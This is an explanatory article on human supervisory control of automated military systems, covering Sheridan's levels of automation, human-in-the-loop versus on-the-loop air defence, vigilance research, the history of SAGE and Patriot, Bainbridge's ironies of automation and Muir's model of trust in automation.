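# Human supervision of automated military systems: monitoring, intervening, and why automation makes both harder

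## What a supervisor of an automated system does

In human supervisory control, a person sets goals for a computer, monitors it and intervenes when necessary, while the computer runs a process from moment to moment. Pilots supervise autopilots this way, and control-room staff supervise power stations. Armed forces use it in air defence, in missile and drone operations, and in much of command and control (C2), meaning the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces. Engineers and psychologists have studied it since the 1960s. The supervisor has less to do than a manual operator had but still has to notice when the automation is wrong and correct it in time, and much of their research concerns this difficulty.

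In a hypothetical air-defence engagement, a missile battery is protecting an airfield when its radar detects an aircraft approaching fast. If the crew work by hand, an operator follows the radar return, estimates the aircraft's course and speed, tries to determine whether it is friendly, chooses a launcher and fires. By the time of firing, the operator has learned a good deal about the aircraft from doing these tasks.

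The battery may also have a computer that tracks the aircraft, classifies it as hostile and recommends a launcher, but no missile leaves until the operator presses a button. This arrangement has a human in the loop, which means the system acts only if a person approves.

If one line of the program is changed so that the computer launches by itself after a short countdown unless the operator presses a stop button, the operator becomes a human on the loop. The radar, screen and missile are the same, but if the operator is distracted, unsure or still asking a neighbouring unit about the aircraft, the battery now shoots, whereas under the approval rule it would hold its fire. The US Army's Patriot missile system has both modes. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, call them management by consent and management by exception,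 the second of which gives the operator about 15 seconds to veto a launch.

### Sheridan's definition and where it came from

The theory of supervisory control began with spacecraft. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was working on teleoperators, vehicles and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. A long radio delay makes continuous steering impossible, because the operator reacts to an outdated picture and the correction arrives later still. According to Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, laboratory experiments had exposed the problem by 1965, and the Surveyor lander then demonstrated it on the Moon. Operators could cope by making a small movement, stopping, and waiting to see the result, but this was slow. Passing the forces on the remote arm back to the operator's hand did not help, because a push that arrives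 late makes the movement unstable.

Sheridan's remedy was to divide the intelligence between the person and a computer at the far end. The person sends a goal, and the computer pursues it using its own sensors, so the delay does not affect fast corrections. In 1967, Sheridan and William Ferrell showed that this arrangement helps even without a delay, because a machine on the spot can react faster than a distant person when a robotic arm is about to hit something or drop what it holds. Faster reactions also make the arrangement attractive in air defence.

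In the strict sense of Sheridan's definition, quoted in the reference article *Supervisory control*, one or more people are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information" from a computer that itself closes a control loop. The computer measures the result of one action and uses it to correct the next, as a thermostat does with a heater. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) extends the term to a computer that condenses data for display, or expands a simple command into detailed actions, without reacting to the results on its own. A computer of the strict kind can act on new information with only blanket authorisation. The supervisor may be unable to tell which kind of computer it is, because everything they see and do passes through it.

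The word "supervisory" comes from an analogy with human staff, who turn general directions into detailed work and report back in summary. In a keynote printed in *1988 Workshop on Human-Machine Symbiotic Systems Proceedings* (Parker and Weisbin, 1989), Sheridan contrasted supervisory control with direct control, where the operator controls every movement, like a puppeteer.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence, follows Sheridan in describing a chain of control with four links: the operator, a human-interactive computer, a task-interactive computer and the controlled process. The human-interactive computer gives the operator advice and passes commands to the task-interactive computer, which directs the process. In the imaginary battery, the first computer drives the operator's console, the second runs the radar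 and the launchers, and the process is the engagement. In normal operation, the operator never deals directly with the task-interactive computer. One console can serve several task-interactive computers, which lets one person supervise many machines. The number one person can manage is called the fan-out.

Sheridan and Hennessy argued that the supervisor of an automated system cannot follow every event in it, and might not be able to weigh all the relevant factors even with every fact available. They wanted the console to present only what a decision requires, draw attention to failures, and suggest courses of action or show their likely results. They also predicted that if the computer uses a capability the operator does not know about, and gives no explanation, the operator will mistake correct behaviour for an error. The layers of a hierarchical system hide their workings from one another,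 which is efficient in normal operation but makes it very hard to determine the system's state when conditions are abnormal.

### Five functions in three loops

Sheridan held that people keep the same five functions across very different automated systems: they plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn.

Planning comes before the automation runs. The battery's officers decide what to protect, which behaviour marks an aircraft as hostile, and how much risk of hitting a friendly aircraft they will accept to stop an attacker. In the 1988 keynote, Sheridan suggested that choosing between such conflicting aims is perhaps the ultimate reason to keep people in complex systems, since machines might eventually take over everything else. Teaching means turning the plan into instructions for the computer, such as an operating mode, a set of map zones or a classification threshold.

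Monitoring means dividing attention among the displays to check that the process stays close to its intended state, and making small adjustments. Intervening means interrupting the automation to give the computer new instructions or to take direct control. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button while the doors are closing. Learning improves the operator's mental model, an understanding of how the system behaves that lets the operator predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations.

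These functions form three nested loops that run at different speeds. The innermost loop is monitoring alone, in which an odd reading leads the supervisor to look closer and then keep watching. The middle loop runs from intervention back to teaching, because a supervisor who has stopped the automation usually has to give it a new goal. The outermost loop runs from learning back to planning. At the battery, an operator might check a doubtful track every few seconds, then stop a launch and re-label the aircraft as friendly. After the shift, the crew might rewrite the rule that misclassified it.

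Problems in the outer loops create work in the inner ones. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) note in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* that the need for monitoring and intervention depends on the quality of the planning and the instructions. If officers define "hostile" too loosely, the operator will later have a few seconds to veto each of a series of bad launches. Hawley and colleagues derive a training sequence from the same diagram, in which operators first learn to monitor and intervene, later to learn and teach, and finally to plan, with periods on the job in between. The order is sensible, but it gives the least experienced operators the tasks that allow the least time to think.

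### Ten levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, introduced a scale of automation with ten intermediate steps. Sheridan later explained in his book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was needed because many people in the 1970s assumed that a system was either automated or not. The table follows the version in Hawley and colleagues, and its last column applies the scale to the decision to launch.

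| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything | No launch |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No launch |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | No launch |
| 4 | Recommends one | No launch |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves | No launch |
| 6 | Carries it out after a limited time unless the person vetoes it | Launch |
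| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Launch |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Launch |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | Launch |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | Launch |

At level 5 the system needs the operator's approval to act, while at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action. This change also separates a human in the loop from a human on the loop. From level 7 up, the operator has no veto, learns of a launch only afterwards, if at all, and can at most prevent the next one by changing the mode. Cummings and colleagues therefore place human interaction with automation at levels 2 to 6.

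Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, and Sheridan replied that it was never meant to. The scale has two gaps that matter for weapons. First, it does not account for time. A veto window of fifteen seconds and one of fifteen minutes both count as level 6, although only the longer one leaves time for a telephone call. Second, a single number cannot describe a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level. The imaginary battery in its approval mode is at level 5 for firing, but its classification of the aircraft may be almost entirely automatic. In that case, the operator approves a launch based on a label that nobody has checked.

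No single level of automation is safest. Cummings and colleagues warn that with too much automation, operators' skills decay, they lose track of events, and they find it slow and difficult to diagnose a failure and take over by hand. Too little automation overloads them with routine work under time pressure and leaves them exposed to their own biases and inconsistency. Chen and colleagues recommend a level at which the workload is challenging but manageable and the operator still knows enough to do the task.

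### Sharing control and trading it

A person and a computer can divide a task in two ways. They share control when each handles a different part of the task at the same time, as when a driver steers while cruise control holds the speed. This lets the person do more than they could alone, or makes the job easier. They trade control when one hands the task to the other. The computer then either stands by as a backup or replaces the person for a while. An air-defence operator who switches from approving each launch to watching a countdown to launch has traded control to the computer.

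When a person and an automated system share control, the designer must decide which parts of the task each one handles. Trading control requires deciding when the person should hand it over and when to take it back. A manual takeover is a trade that gives control to the person, generally at a bad moment, because something has gone wrong. Researchers still disagree about which arrangement is better. For cars, *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) treats the choice as an open debate about the pitfalls of automation.

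### What intervention depends on

An operator cannot correct a system without knowing what is going on. Situation awareness is the usual term for this knowledge, and the psychologist Mica Endsley divided it into three parts: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. For the battery's operator, this means seeing the track, recognising it as a friendly aircraft on its way home, and anticipating that it will cross the zone in which the computer fires. Hawley and colleagues call situation awareness a prerequisite for effective intervention. They think it comes from taking a meaningful part in the process, and automation tends to reduce that participation.

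A person who has not been actively controlling a system takes over more slowly and less well, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Over months, the person's manual skills also fade. Simulator sessions are the standard remedy, but they cannot cover faults that nobody has foreseen.

Monitoring is also hard because people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Hawley and colleagues cite studies in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep watching a largely uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Designers have tried to keep operators attentive by making them fill in a log, but operators can do this without taking in what they write. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers install an automatic controller because it presumably does the job better than a person, and then ask a person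 to check that it is doing the job properly. The checker has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes considerable expertise.

An attentive supervisor can still make mistakes through automation bias, which means relying on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. For example, an operator might read the label "hostile" and not check the aircraft's altitude. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in which about half of the participants followed an automated aid when it misdiagnosed a fault.

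In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the two broader errors misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse, which is failing to rely on it when one should. Letting the countdown run out on a friendly aircraft is an example of misuse. An operator who switches the computer to manual because of last week's false alarms, and then misses a real attack, has committed disuse. Which error an operator commits depends largely on trust, the expectation that the automation will do its task. A crew can trust the same machine too much or too little.

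## Why armed forces automated: the limits of human information processing, 1940s to 2000

Armed forces kept automating despite these problems because people working by hand also failed, even with training and effort. Evidence of this began to accumulate in the Second World War, when British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. A radar observer had to watch a screen throughout a long flight for the blip that marked a U-boat. Observers were well trained and had every reason to stay alert, but they missed more U-boats the longer a watch lasted.

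### Watching a radar screen

In 1943, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators were missing targets. According to Noyes, the operators worked eight-hour shifts, and Mackworth noticed that they began to miss many targets after a fairly short time. To study the decline in a laboratory, he built a device later known as the Clock Test. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps, the pointer skipped a step, and the participant had to report it. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

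Performance fell after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, but a break at that point restored it completely. Shalev calls the fall drastic, but *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the research for crews of armoured vehicles, puts it at about 10 percent in the first half-hour, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. Mackworth also tested ways to keep people alert. Those who had to listen for a telephone call while watching did worse overall, but they improved sharply when someone called after an hour and urged them to try harder. Warning people to expect more signals while an aircraft crossed a danger zone had no effect.

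Later experiments found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it comes in the first 15. More demanding tasks gave mixed results. When Harry Jerison had people watch three displays at once, their performance fell from the first signal. Jack Adams and colleagues used 6 to 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although their participants missed signals throughout.

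Psychologists still disagree about whether observers become worse over time at telling a signal from the background or less willing to report one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as hits. It measures sensitivity as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. In an invented example, an observer who begins with 80 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms has a d′ of about 2.5. An hour later, the hits have fallen to 60 percent. If the false alarms have fallen to 1 percent, d′ is about 2.6, and the observer has only become more cautious. If the false alarms are still at 5 percent, d′ has dropped to 1.9, and the observer has become worse at recognising the signal.

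*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes two 1963 studies that reached opposite conclusions about why observers detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers grew more cautious about reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found that they became less sensitive to signals. A third possibility is that observers stop attending for a while because they look away or daydream. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews recent work in which caution and lapses of attention predict the decline more consistently than lost sensitivity does. The cause matters to designers because a brighter blip should help an observer whose sensitivity has fallen, but it won't help one who has looked away.

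Noyes reports that performance in Mackworth's experiments improved with shorter watches, breaks, feedback on results and, in the short term, amphetamines. None of these requires a computer, so the vigilance studies are a better argument for changing the duty roster than for automating, especially since automation leaves a person watching for rare failures, much as Mackworth's participants watched for a skipped step.

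### Too many aircraft at once

A crowded screen caused failures that a break could not prevent. In 1950, Lefford and Taubman tested four US naval officers in a full-size model of a radar aircraft's cabin (*Preliminary Studies of Detection Time and Other Factors Involved in AEW Performance*). Over half an hour, 15 simulated aircraft appeared on a screen covering a radius of 200 miles. The officers had to report each new aircraft at once and then keep estimating its position, course and speed. With nothing else on the screen, they noticed a new aircraft in 6 seconds on average, less than one 10-second sweep of the radar. With 14 others already there, they took 81 seconds, long enough for an aircraft flying at 500 knots to cover about 11 nautical miles.

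The officers marked about 5.26 positions a minute however many aircraft were present. If they divided these marks equally among 15 aircraft, each would get a new one roughly every three minutes, during which a 500-knot aircraft moves about 24 nautical miles. Half of their bearings were within 1.76 degrees of the true figure, but their speed estimates were off by 130 knots on average.

The same research group then varied the rate of events in *Functional Relationship of Time Density to the Detection* (Sinaiko, Lefford and Taubman, 1951), raising it from one a minute to five during a 25-minute session. At the slowest rate, the officers reported every new aircraft within a minute, and at the fastest they reported 56 percent. They recognised the radio signal that marks an aircraft as friendly in 85 percent of cases at first, and in fewer than 40 percent by the end. Even at the slowest rate, they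 reported only 16 percent of course changes within a minute, and this fell to 3 percent at the fastest.

Sinaiko and colleagues warned that event rate, number of aircraft and time on task all rose together, as they would in a real raid, so the experiment could not show which of them impaired performance. Both experiments also used only a few officers and the equipment of the time. Still, the experiments support automation more directly than Mackworth's clock test does. A computer can compare each aircraft's latest position with the previous one to find the turns that the officers missed, for as many aircraft as its memory holds.

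Laboratory work in the same decade measured other limits. In 1952, the British psychologist William Hick found that the time a person needs to choose a response grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so each doubling of the options adds about the same delay. In 1956, the American psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold around seven items in immediate memory. An operator choosing among eight launchers instead of four loses only a fraction of a second, but would find it much harder to remember what 15 aircraft were doing a minute ago.

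In *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, Moray (1980) drew such findings together for designers of automated systems. The eye is highly directional, so a person facing a wide console must check its instruments one after another. Each reading is somewhat ambiguous, and the operator needs it mainly to predict what will happen next. Moray thought designers had sensed these limits before anyone measured them, since most processes that people control by hand are slow and the fast ones are nearly always automatic. He admitted that there was very little direct research on supervisory control, so he was extrapolating from laboratory tasks in which subjects with little practice handled two or three variables for a few hours at most.

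### From guns to missiles

Anti-aircraft gunners in the first half of the twentieth century had little information to process. They found aircraft by eye and ear, fired at whatever threatened them, and tried to fill the sky with what Hawley and colleagues call a "curtain of steel". Neighbouring units hardly coordinated. Early radar let gunners detect aircraft from farther away and determine their direction more accurately, but each unit still fought on its own.

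Long-range bombers changed this in the mid-1950s. A single bomber might carry a nuclear weapon, so the defenders had to stop it far from its target. Guided missiles could reach that far but cost too much to fire in quantity. Commanders had to pick the best-placed unit and have it fire one missile, or at most two, at each bomber. They also had to direct fighters through the same airspace without shooting them down. To do both, they needed to know the current position of every aircraft and launcher.

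The US Air Force's answer was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. The government had authorised 75 permanent radar stations in 1950, but *The Birth of SAGE*, Air Defense Command's official history, records that various authorities doubted this had changed much. Its first chapter covers an "automation debate" that ran from 1951 to 1953. Everett, Zraket and Bennington, engineers who built the system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *A Data Processing System for Air Defense* that the growing air threat had made manual coordination and data processing obsolete. They cited General Earle Partridge, the head of North American air defence, who in September 1957 called for a defence that could work instantly and cover the whole United States.

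Computers at SAGE's 23 sites in the United States and Canada processed radar and weather reports and coordinated weapons. Each operator saw the air traffic in one assigned area and pointed a light gun at an aircraft on the screen to give it an identification number. According to MITRE, which took over the engineering in 1958, developers expanded an experimental network on Cape Cod into a working prototype between 1955 and 1957. The full system was ready in 1963. By then, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles.

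The limits of human operators were the stated reason for SAGE, but they may not be why the generals chose it. In *The Air Force Goes Digital*, a student thesis, Rozee (2015) argues that they preferred it to a rival system, ADIS, largely because of salesmanship, personal connections and their own preferred ways of commanding. A student thesis carries limited weight against the official record. The two explanations are compatible, though, because a real shortage of human capacity did not determine which system to buy.

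The US Army built smaller systems for its missile units. The AN/TSQ-51 Missile Mentor, and later the AN/TSQ-73 Missile Minder, sent commands, status reports and intelligence over electronic data links, which were faster than voice. The Missile Minder also evaluated threats and recommended which unit should engage which aircraft. Operators could also let it generate the commands for an air battle automatically. On Sheridan's ten-level scale, this moved the system from level 4, where it recommends an action, to level 6 or higher, where it acts without waiting for approval. The Army expected the Missile Minder to save on staff because it needed fewer operators and less skilled maintenance workers than its predecessors. In the early 1980s, the Patriot missile system moved part of this decision logic into the weapon itself.

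### A time budget

The argument from speed can be set out as a sum. The defenders have the time the attacker takes to fly from the point of detection to the last point at which they can usefully hit it, less the flight time of their own missile:

time to decide = (detection range − interception range) ÷ closing speed − missile flight time

They must subtract the time each human step takes from this. The ranges and speeds in the table are invented for illustration, and the defending missile averages 1 km per second. The operator takes 30 seconds to identify the aircraft, 15 to choose a launcher, and 15 to give the order and fire. Only the time to notice the attacker comes from an experiment, by Lefford and Taubman: 6 seconds on an empty screen and 81 on a busy one.

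| Attacker | Detected at | Must be hit by | Closing speed | Time to decide | Left over, empty screen | Left over, busy screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-flying bomber | 200 km | 50 km | 0.25 km/s | 550 s | 484 s | 409 s |
| Low-flying jet | 40 km | 10 km | 0.3 km/s | 90 s | 24 s | 51 s too late |
| Ballistic missile | 100 km | 20 km | 2 km/s | 20 s | 46 s too late | 121 s too late |

A crew working by hand can easily stop one bomber, but if the steps after noticing it take a minute per aircraft, one operator can deal with only about nine in the 550 seconds available. Stopping a raid of 20 takes more operators, who must coordinate so that two do not fire at the same bomber while another gets through. SAGE and the Missile Minder addressed this problem.

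A crew working without computer support is too slow to stop a ballistic missile, even when it is the only target on the screen. If a computer detects and identifies the missile and chooses the launcher almost instantly, and the operator takes 10 seconds to read and approve the recommendation, the launch is in time with 10 seconds to spare. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, Hawley (1994) argued that the Army's then-current and future systems needed computer support because their time windows were "simply too short to consider any other approach."

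The calculation also shows two weaknesses in the argument for automation. First, better radar can give the crew more time too. If the defenders detect the ballistic missile at 200 km instead of 100, they have 70 seconds to decide, which is just enough for the manual crew with an otherwise empty screen. Better radar helps less against a low-flying jet, because the curve of the Earth hides it. Second, a system that has to fire automatically at ballistic missiles can still leave the decision about a lone aircraft to the crew, who may have several minutes to find out who is flying it.

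### Who should do what

Once machines could take over parts of a job, designers needed a rule for dividing it. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts compared the strengths of people and machines in a list that textbooks still print. The rule was to give each task to whichever did it better. Machines are more consistent than people but less flexible, so a computer should track aircraft and a person should judge the ambiguous ones. Hawley and colleagues think this worked reasonably well as long as machines had little intelligence. The rule became harder to apply when computers took on perception and judgement, because the strengths listed for people and machines began to overlap.

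Nehemiah Jordan objected in 1963 that comparing people with machines was a mistake. He warned that a human being is "at least not a machine like the machines that men make". He argued that people and machines are complements, and that designers should ask how the two can do a task together. In air defence, this would mean designing systems so that the computer and the operator identify an aircraft together, with the computer showing its evidence and the operator adding what a neighbouring unit has said over the radio. According to Hawley and colleagues, Jordan's idea had little immediate effect on practice.

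Designers more often gave the machine whatever it could do, a rule that Hawley and colleagues attribute to Alphonse Chapanis, writing in 1970. The arguments for it are that making a machine more reliable costs less than making a person more reliable, and that many systems perform better overall when machines do most of the work. The rule is hard to dispute for the ballistic missile in the table, because a person cannot do the job in time.

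Its weakness is that people get whatever was too difficult or too expensive to automate, and nobody has designed those leftover tasks as a job. In the imaginary battery, the computer might track, classify and assign launchers. The operator would then keep a log, restart a frozen display, answer the telephone, and decide about an aircraft whose identification equipment has failed. Each duty is manageable, but the operator learns little about the air battle from doing them. When that aircraft needs a decision, the operator has not followed it since it entered the screen and does not know why the computer classified it as it did.

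In 1987, Barry Kantowitz and Robert Sorkin considered an incoherent set of tasks a subtler danger than too much or too little work. An overloaded supervisor will usually complain, and managers can see when one is idle, but a supervisor with a fragmented job may look suitably busy and still be unable to form a mental model of the process. Hawley and colleagues add that designers who follow this rule often regard people as a source of unpredictable variation and keep them only as a last resort. The out-of-the-loop problem makes a person in that role a poor backup.

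Designers do not choose every allocation. Robert Bailey observed in 1983 that managers decide some in advance and that performance requirements settle others. For instance, nobody would let a computer launch nuclear missiles without human consent, or ask a person to do complex calculations when a computer is available. Formal methods such as Fitts's apply to the remaining functions, and some functions have to be broken into smaller parts before anyone can assign them.

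By 2000, some researchers were recommending nearly the opposite of Chapanis's rule. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that designers should keep people actively involved even if a fully automatic system would, in theory, perform better. They advised designers to weigh the automation's reliability, the consequences if it fails, and its effects on workload, awareness, complacency and skill. Hawley's 1994 report examined another approach, flexible automation, in which the operator trades control with the computer as the workload changes. This adds work of its own, because the operator must program the aid and switch it on and off, and has the least time to do so when help is most needed.

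### Doctrine in the 1990s

After the 1991 Gulf War, American planners extended the argument from air defence to whole armies. Hawley borrowed the phrase "non-contiguous in time and space" from the Army's new operations manual, FM 100-5, to describe the battles it anticipated, in which many small, mobile units would fight far apart. *Joint Vision 2010*, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 1996, made information superiority central to future operations, defining it as the ability to "collect, process, and disseminate an uninterrupted flow of information" while denying the enemy the same. It predicted that information technology would help commanders sort and prioritise what they received. In 1998, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka argued in the magazine *Proceedings* for network-centric warfare, in which links between sensors, commanders and weapons would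 let forces decide and act faster. Their proposal later influenced official policy.

The Army called its own programme digitization. It put networked computers into combat units so that commanders and soldiers could see the same map of friendly and enemy positions. In *Automation Integration*, Barnett and Meliza (2003) give its aims as greater combat capability and fewer attacks on friendly troops. Units were meant to understand the situation better and to plan and act more quickly. Only one person can speak at a time on a voice radio channel. Digital messages travel in both directions almost at once, which removes a delay in sending information, but someone still has to read them.

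Doctrine treated the flow of information mainly as an advantage over an enemy. Human-factors researchers accepted the need for automation but examined the work that the flow created. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report for the Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues attributed the demand for automated aids to the growing complexity of military missions, which ranged from humanitarian assistance to major wars. They noted that the aids rested on an assumption that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. Some experiments supported this assumption, but Robert Sorkin and David Woods had shown in 1985 that the alarm setting at which a monitoring aid performs best alone is not always the one at which the aid and its operator perform best together, so a more accurate aid does not guarantee a better team.

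Barnett and Meliza compared soldiers' experience of digitization with a catalogue of 114 problems that researchers had compiled from airline cockpits. They excluded ten that were specific to aviation and one they could not classify, and found counterparts in Army units for 64 of the remaining 103, or 62 percent. They judged the matches themselves, so the percentage is only a rough guide. In one example, tactical doctrine required vehicle leaders to keep their heads out of the hatch much of the time, but the new screens drew their attention inside. Soldiers also often assumed that a working computer was connected to the network when it was not. They came to expect an icon for every friendly unit nearby, and if one was missing, they might mistake the unit for an enemy and fire on it.

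## Muir's account of trust and intervention, 1983 to 1994

A soldier who trusts an incomplete digital map is relying on a display that has usually been right. In the 1980s, two researchers on industrial automation developed much of the theory behind this kind of error. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied what happens to the skills and knowledge of a person who has to take over from a machine. Bonnie Muir, at the University of Toronto, studied how that person decides whether to take over.

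### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is a five-page paper about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. It mainly argues that operators may matter more as control systems become more advanced. Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and wants to remove them. Designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble once a plant is running. They also leave the operator with whatever they cannot automate, including watching the automation and, if it goes wrong, calling someone more experienced or taking over.

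Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with few actions, and the output settles smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings back and forth. Skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to correct and when, so a formerly expert operator may handle the plant like a beginner after a long period of monitoring. If a reading then looks strange, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. Bainbridge argues that the operator needs more skill and less other work than average during a takeover, because something has usually already gone wrong.

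Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault also takes knowledge of how the process behaves. People build this knowledge by acting and seeing the results, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

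The operator also needs up-to-date knowledge. Bainbridge observed that people controlling a process remember the predictions and decisions they have made from the readings, rather than the raw readings, and that these take time to build up. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must act within seconds of an alarm has no time to do this. In the imaginary air-defence battery, an operator with 15 seconds to veto a launch can read the label "hostile", but may not know that the aircraft turned away two minutes ago.

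Monitoring is no easier. The vigilance decrement makes automatic alarms necessary, and then someone has to notice if an alarm stops working. The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the computer weighs more factors and works faster. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since the operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, using the same human judgement that designers may have installed the computer to replace.

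Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. In Parasuraman and Riley's later terms, this switching was disuse, but it also gave the operators practice. She suggested that operators control the process manually for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator where that was impossible.

Her other remedies have drawbacks too. An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. If a person has to check a computer's decisions, she thought the computer should use a method and pace the person can follow, even if another method is technically better. Designers could keep operators alert by making the computer fail more often, but then the operators would stop trusting it. She concluded that the most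 successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by brief references to other people's studies. She did not measure how fast skills fade or how much worse a takeover becomes, and a chemical plant, unlike an air battle, has no enemy. Her reasoning still applies to military work in which long periods of correct automatic operation are followed by a sudden need for a person who has not been controlling the process.

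### The choice between automatic and manual control

Muir's 1987 paper, *Trust between humans and machines, and the design of decision aids*, asked how designers could make aids that people trust and therefore use appropriately. In 1994 she extended the question to supervisory control in *Trust in automation: Part I*. A supervisor must choose between automatic and manual control. Muir argued that this choice has important consequences for the system's performance and may depend partly on the supervisor's trust in the automation. Nobody had tested this idea, and there was no model of trust in machines on which to base a test, so she set out to develop such a model.

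An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Of every 100 aircraft that approach the battery, 90 send a working identification signal and 10 are silent. The computer classifies 98 percent of the signalling aircraft correctly but only 60 percent of the silent ones. An operator working by hand classifies 80 percent of each group correctly.

| How the operator uses the computer | Average errors per 100 aircraft |
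|---|---|
| Always works by hand | 20 |
| Always accepts the computer's label | 5.8 |
| Takes over only for silent aircraft | 3.8 |

The equipment and the operator's skill are the same in every row. Taking over at the right times removes about a third of the computer's errors, while taking over every time more than triples them.

Muir argued for studying this decision because of its consequences. In her 1994 summary of the argument, she did not claim that operators must intervene more and more often. Bainbridge did not claim this either. She thought the operator's contribution could become more crucial, and her point about training assumes that good automation rarely needs an operator to intervene.

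Two US Air Force captains who used Muir's work wrote about growing reliance on information systems and automation. Fields (2001), in *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust*, described a service that depended more and more on complex information systems and was more vulnerable as a result. Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, pointed to four years of effort to modernise and automate Air Force command and control. Both drew on Muir for an account of trust and for experimental findings, such as that people monitor automation less closely when it seems to be working. Fields cited her 1994 paper for some of these findings, but that paper contains the theory, and Muir and Neville Moray published the experiments in 1996.

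### Three expectations and three stages

Muir built her model from two studies of trust between people. The sociologist Bernard Barber argued in 1983 that trust consists of three expectations. Persistence is the expectation that natural and moral laws will continue to hold, so that the world stays predictable. Technical competence is the expectation that someone can do the job. It may rest on their expert knowledge, technical skill or performance of everyday routines. Fiduciary responsibility is the expectation that someone will put another person's interests before their own. People depend on it when they cannot judge the other's competence, as a patient does with a surgeon.

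In 1985 the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna described how trust develops between romantic partners. It begins with predictability, which comes from seeing how the partner behaves. It then rests on dependability, a belief about what kind of person the partner is. The last stage is faith, which covers future situations for which there is no direct evidence.

Muir paired each expectation with each stage, so an operator can hold any of the expectations on any of the three grounds. The table applies these pairings to the battery.

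| Expectation | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The radar has behaved the same way on every shift | The radar is a stable piece of equipment | It will remain stable under jamming |
| Technical competence | The computer has labelled known aircraft correctly | It is good at telling friend from enemy | It will label an unfamiliar type correctly |
| Fiduciary responsibility | Its recommendations have respected the crew's orders | Its designers took care to protect friendly aircraft | It will protect them in a battle too fast to check |

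Responsibility is the hardest of these expectations to transfer to machines, because a computer has no interests to set aside. Fields interpreted responsibility as trust in the intentions of the system's designer. A crew may never meet the designer and can judge those intentions only from how the system behaves.

Daly describes Muir's 1987 model as a linear combination of Barber's expectations and the interactions between them. If P, C and R stand for perceived persistence, competence and responsibility, trust can take the form:

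T = b₀ + b₁P + b₂C + b₃R + b₄PC + b₅PR + b₆CR + b₇PCR

The weights, b₀ to b₇, would have to come from data. The interaction terms allow a failure on one expectation to reduce how much the others add to trust. Suppose each expectation runs from 0 to 1 and all three start at 1. The crew then comes to believe that an enemy has tampered with the computer's data, so R falls to 0. If trust were the average of the three expectations, it would fall only to 0.67. If it were 0.1P + 0.1C + 0.1R + 0.7PCR, it would fall to 0.2. The second result seems closer to how a sensible crew would react, because excellent processing of false data is of little use to them.

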